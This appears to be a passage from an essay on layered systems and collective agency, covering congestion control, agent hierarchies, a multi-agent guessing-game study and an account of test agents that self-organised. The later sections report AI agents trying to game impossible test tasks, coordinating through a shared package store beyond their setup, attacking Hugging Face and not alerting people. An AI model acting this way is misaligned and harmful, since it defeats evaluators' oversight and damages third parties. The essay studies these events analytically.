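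Bennett defines intelligence as the efficiency of adaptation, or how few examples and how little energy a system needs to learn a task. A model that can pass exams in law, medicine and physics may have read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. A child who learns to speak from far fewer words can be more intelligent than the model by this definition. Bennett limits the claim to the way people commonly build and run AI today.

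The difference in efficiency is real in many cases. A human brain, for example, runs on about 20 watts. But delegation is only one possible reason for the difference. Brains don't move data between a separate memory and processor as most computers do, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Bennett proposes comparing learning systems that differ in which layers can adapt, which could isolate the effect of delegation.

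He also mentions a kind of chip that could help with this, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007, however, that circuits made from an FPGA's general-purpose logic took up about 35 times the area of equivalent fixed circuits and used about 14 times as much power in operation. A machine with adaptable hardware would save energy only if adapting saved more than the extra energy its reconfigurable circuits used.

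Computers also look less static over longer periods. For example, chip designers have added special units for matrix multiplication because neural networks do so much of it. Bennett treats engineers as a lower layer that we cut off from the chip once it is built. If we include them, the whole system adapts at every level, but a new chip takes years, while a cell can change its gene activity within hours.

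### What a fixed layer makes possible

John Doyle, cited earlier for his work with Matni on layered control, sees fixed layers differently. In *Architecture, Constraints, and Behavior* (2011), he and the physician Marie Csete discuss "constraints that deconstrain", rules that give everything around them more freedom by staying the same.

The Internet Protocol, for example, fixes how computers address and format packets of data, but not what the packets contain or what kind of link they travel over. This let people add video calls above it and fibre-optic cables below it without redesigning one to suit the other. To run 20 kinds of application over 10 kinds of link without a shared protocol, engineers might have to make 200 pairs compatible, whereas with one they only have to make each of the 30 kinds of application and link work with the protocol.

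The x86 instruction set has had a similar effect. Some programs from the 1980s still run on recent processors, although the circuits inside have changed almost completely. Many of these circuits adapt while a program runs. When a program is about to take one of two paths, the processor predicts which one, based on what the program did before. A wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the result, so designers can keep improving the predictions without telling programmers.

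Living things also have fixed layers near the bottom, yet they still adapt. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to turn genes into proteins, and that code has hardly changed in billions of years, while the proteins vary enormously.

This objection fits Bennett's mathematics, because the Law of the Stack limits an upper layer by how many options the lower policy leaves open, whether or not that policy can change. An instruction set leaves open every program that fits in memory. Even one kilobyte can hold 2^8192 patterns, so this limit is unlikely to be what constrains AI.

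Bennett has a better argument about resource use. He notes that one interface can have many implementations, and that the interface hides their differences in time, energy and information. A calculation often takes many times as long in Python as in C, although the answer is the same. A fixed layer may rule out very little and still make some things wasteful.

Fixed layers are also hard to replace once much else depends on them. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that spread around the world, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. Engineers specified a successor, IPv6, in the 1990s, but the two versions still run side by side. Doyle and Csete's argument therefore refutes the general claim that static lower layers prevent adaptation, but not the narrower claim that a badly chosen one can make adaptation slow and expensive.

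### A layer that pursues a goal: congestion control

The layer just above the Internet Protocol adapts all the time. In October 1986, the connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Overloaded links were dropping packets, and computers sent them again, which made the overload worse. In 1988, Van Jacobson published a remedy in which each computer would slow down when its packets went missing and cautiously speed up when they got through.

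Researchers later found that rules of this kind solve an optimisation problem that nobody had written into them. Mung Chiang, Steven Low, Robert Calderbank and John Doyle built a general theory of networks on this idea in *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (2007).

A small example shows how it works. Two senders share a link with a capacity of 10 units, and each has a utility equal to the natural logarithm of its rate, so an extra unit matters less to a sender that already has a lot. The best division of the link maximises

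log x₁ + log x₂, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10

Suppose the link charges a price p for each unit. This is a signal rather than money, and on a real network it might be a delay or a lost packet. If we subtract the charge for exceeding the capacity, the problem separates into parts:

log x₁ + log x₂ − p(x₁ + x₂ − 10) = (log x₁ − px₁) + (log x₂ − px₂) + 10p

Each bracket contains only one sender's rate, so each sender can maximise its own bracket without knowing about the other sender. The maximum is where 1/x = p, so each sends at a rate of 1/p. The link raises its price when the total rate is above 10 and lowers it when the total is below 10. The table shows the results when the price starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.005 for each unit of overload.

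| Round | Price | Each sender's rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 5.66 | 11.32 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 5.09 | 10.18 |
| Eventually | 0.200 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Total utility is 3.22 when both senders transmit at a rate of 5, compared with 3.18 at rates of 6 and 4, and 2.20 at 9 and 1. Together, the senders and the link reach the division that maximises total utility, although no component represents that total. Neither sender has information about the capacity or the other's rate, and the link has no information about utilities.

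The network also adjusts when a third sender joins. The price rises to 0.3 and each sender gets 3.33 units, which is again the best division. A model with one agent that maximises total utility correctly predicts the outcome in each case, so the network is a good candidate for a collective agent on the causal test. As with the radiator, the speed of adjustment matters, because the price swings up and down instead of settling if the link changes it by more than 0.04 per unit of overload.

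Chiang and colleagues extend the method from the computers on a network to the network's layers. One layer can set sending rates, another the routes, and another the power of a radio transmitter, while the layers pass prices to each other. Dividing the same overall problem differently gives a different set of layers.

The result depends on every sender following the rule. If one sends 4/p instead of 1/p, the price settles at 0.5, and that sender gets 8 units while the other gets 2. The network now maximises 4 log x₁ + log x₂, so one sender has changed the goal of the whole network. On the real internet, a program can similarly get a larger share by opening several connections. Different computers also use different rules, and if some respond to lost packets and others to delays, there may be more than one equilibrium.

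Congestion control shows that adaptation in a computing stack is not limited to the top. Engineers wrote the senders' rules to prevent collapses, so the example does not show that goals arise without designers. But the engineers did not write down the total utility that those rules turned out to maximise.

### An agent hierarchy built on purpose

A congestion-control program can change how fast it sends data but cannot invent a new way to send it. Agents built on language models have much more freedom because they can write and run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Each member of a group of these agents can therefore pursue a goal by means that its designer didn't specify.

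*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) arranges such agents in seven levels, from single actions that take seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level keeps a short file that summarises the level below. Instructions travel down, and summaries and problems that need a decision travel up. A session called the driver starts at intervals, reads the files, assigns work and records the new state before it ends.

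This system reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning over ten days, while a person checked in once a day. The driver woke 211 times and lost its working memory 47 times, but it carried on from the files each time, so the goal outlasted every session. Workers also had some freedom. On one problem, the driver sent a worker new directions every half hour while the worker tried out changes, and together they cut the time for one training step from 958 seconds to 180.

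Written instructions were not always enough. One worker ended its turn before the job it was watching had finished, which left the machine idle. The driver then added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. A program that kept workers from stopping before their jobs had finished finally solved the problem.

Nijkamp and colleagues describe a single deployment and call it an existence proof. A person chose its goal, and designers decided which agents report to which, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze. The deployment shows that a hierarchy of agents can carry out a goal for days, but not whether agents would form a larger agent if people didn't set the goal and hierarchy. This question matters in practice because *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems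 more capable than large human organisations.

### Do groups of language models have structure of their own?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such structure in a simple setting by having groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

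The game is hard for agents that all respond in the same way. Suppose the total is 4 too low. If all ten add 1, it is 6 too high, and if they all then subtract 1, it is 4 too low again. The group can win if four of them add 1 and the rest change nothing, but nobody can tell them which four. In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

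Riedl compared three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, they got a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's present state says more about its future than its members' states do when taken one at a time. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the members' guesses, adjusted for the target, the score is

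I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

where I again stands for information, measured in bits. To see what the score measures, imagine just two agents that each answer 0 or 1 at random, except that they keep matching if they matched before and keep differing if they differed. Take "match or differ" as the state of the pair. Knowing the present state predicts the next one perfectly, which is worth 1 bit, but either agent's answer alone predicts nothing. The score is 1. If both agents instead always repeat one shared answer, and this answer is the state of the pair, each agent predicts it perfectly and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A positive score indicates synergy, information that the members carry only jointly. Overlap between members, called redundancy, pulls the score down.

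On average, the evidence favoured synergy in all three conditions, but it was weak for any single group. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent that would pass by chance if there were no synergy. But the combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant. A combined test can detect a slight tendency that most groups share, but it can also pick up a slight flaw in the randomised data used for comparison. Riedl repeated the analysis with several corrections for this kind of error, and the result held.

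The three conditions differed more in other respects. Agents with personas developed more consistent individual habits, and the instruction to think about others strengthened these habits. One agent justified its guess by its experience of rounding up cattle. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in groups with that instruction. Even in those groups, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were each adjusting to the shared feedback rather than forming complicated joint arrangements.

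*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a paper from October 2026, presents these results as a model for testing claims that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. It describes the instruction as moving groups from chaos to stable collective behaviour. That is a fair description of the measurements, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles.

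Of four other models, the three larger ones showed similar signs of synergy, while the small one mostly kept overshooting in both directions. One of the larger models, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to work out what the others would do.

Synergy is also a weaker property than agency. Riedl points out that it occurs in very simple systems, and the two agents that preserve a match have no goal. In the guessing game, the goal came from the instructions every agent received, though a division of labour may have emerged. A researcher could test how robust that division is by changing the target halfway through, or by replacing a few agents, and seeing whether the group recovers faster than a newly formed one.

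### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, a much larger group formed among agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test their skill at computer security. Some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Many of the agents that joined in went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

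The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 long transcripts, so they had to rely on AI systems for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact the report.

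The test mistakenly included impossible tasks, and many of the agents had one. These agents, including the one that started the board on 8 July, looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and exchanged over a thousand messages.

About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task arrived and took a name beginning with PHASEONE. The founder gave it a file of earlier work, and it began to assign projects to other agents. It wrote that they should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". METR estimates that PHASEONE sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE.

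Other roles developed. Some agents owned a project, and others were recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their allotted work and asked them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances but would inform the rest. One agent promised to do this and then asked for a two-hour delay. Another pressed it to keep its word, and it seems to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

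The agents also invented rules for sharing resources, such as using HOLD and STOP to pause work and VETO to block a proposal. These rules did not always help. One agent invited vetoes on its plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead, and others overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

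Leadership shifted over time, and some agents did not follow it. By 11 July, PHASEONE was sending only about a twentieth of the assignments, and other coordinators had become more active. When the attack began, over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board soon joined it. A few refused, and *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) collects these cases from reports by METR and OpenAI. Some agents walked away, one declined because it judged the activity malicious, and at least one used a veto to stop another's plan. But hesitation rarely changed what an agent did. A handful considered alerting a person, and none did.

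### One actor or many?

Alexei Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that these agents produced a higher-level entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board. Nobody set it up, it had different roles, and its conventions and projects outlasted individual members. Most importantly for his argument, agents treated its demands as reasons to act. The agent that hesitated over its promise had earlier written, "We should obey collective". On his account, the agents created an order together and then found that it constrained them.

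Grinbaum places the Board between a mere collection of agents and something like a corporation, because it had no clear membership and no single procedure for making decisions. He does not claim that it was conscious or that its demands were legitimate. He also warns that what an agent writes about its reasons may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

Tomer Simon, who studied how people communicate in disasters before turning to these agents, sees a social network with a temporary hierarchy. He adds, "Nor did the population act as one." He thinks it is more accurate to describe a range of responses, from agents that directed the work to agents that refused it. He also discusses an earlier case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents left about 17,000 edits on a nearly abandoned programming wiki. They shared answers and made backup pages when a moderator began deleting their work. The published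 accounts record no hierarchy among them, so a shared channel alone may not be enough to produce one.

Dissent alone doesn't rule out a larger agent. A firm can act as one agent even when some employees object or resign, and few agents on the board did either. A greater problem for Grinbaum's reading is that the agents were alike from the start. They ran on a small number of models, and many had the same impossible task. They may therefore have acted alike without the group having a goal of its own, as people in a street do when they all run for shelter from the rain.

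Much of the board's behaviour could come from one larger agent or from many separate ones. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required, but they didn't rely on those answers because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them. We can predict much of what the board did over the following days by treating it as one agent that wanted passing scores and held this false belief. But nearly every member wanted and believed the same thing, so we can make the same prediction by considering each member separately.

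The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk are better evidence, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to gather information it would never use. But even these are ambiguous, since some of the agents that volunteered thought they had already been disqualified and had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too great. Another agent still had a lot of work time left and worried about giving it up, but let others persuade it to go ahead.

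The evidence on persistence is mixed too. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. Other coordinators were working the next day, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. The conventions clearly lasted longer than the agents that invented them, but it is less clear that a collective goal did, because newcomers with similar tasks could have brought the same goal with them.

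To pass the causal test, a model that treats the board as one agent would have to predict how the board responds when someone changes its circumstances, and a record of one episode cannot show that. In a contained simulation, researchers could let a similar group form and then give half its members tasks they could solve alone. If those members left, the board would look like a meeting place for agents with a common problem. If they stayed and kept taking risks for projects that no longer helped them, the case that the group had a goal of its own would be much stronger.
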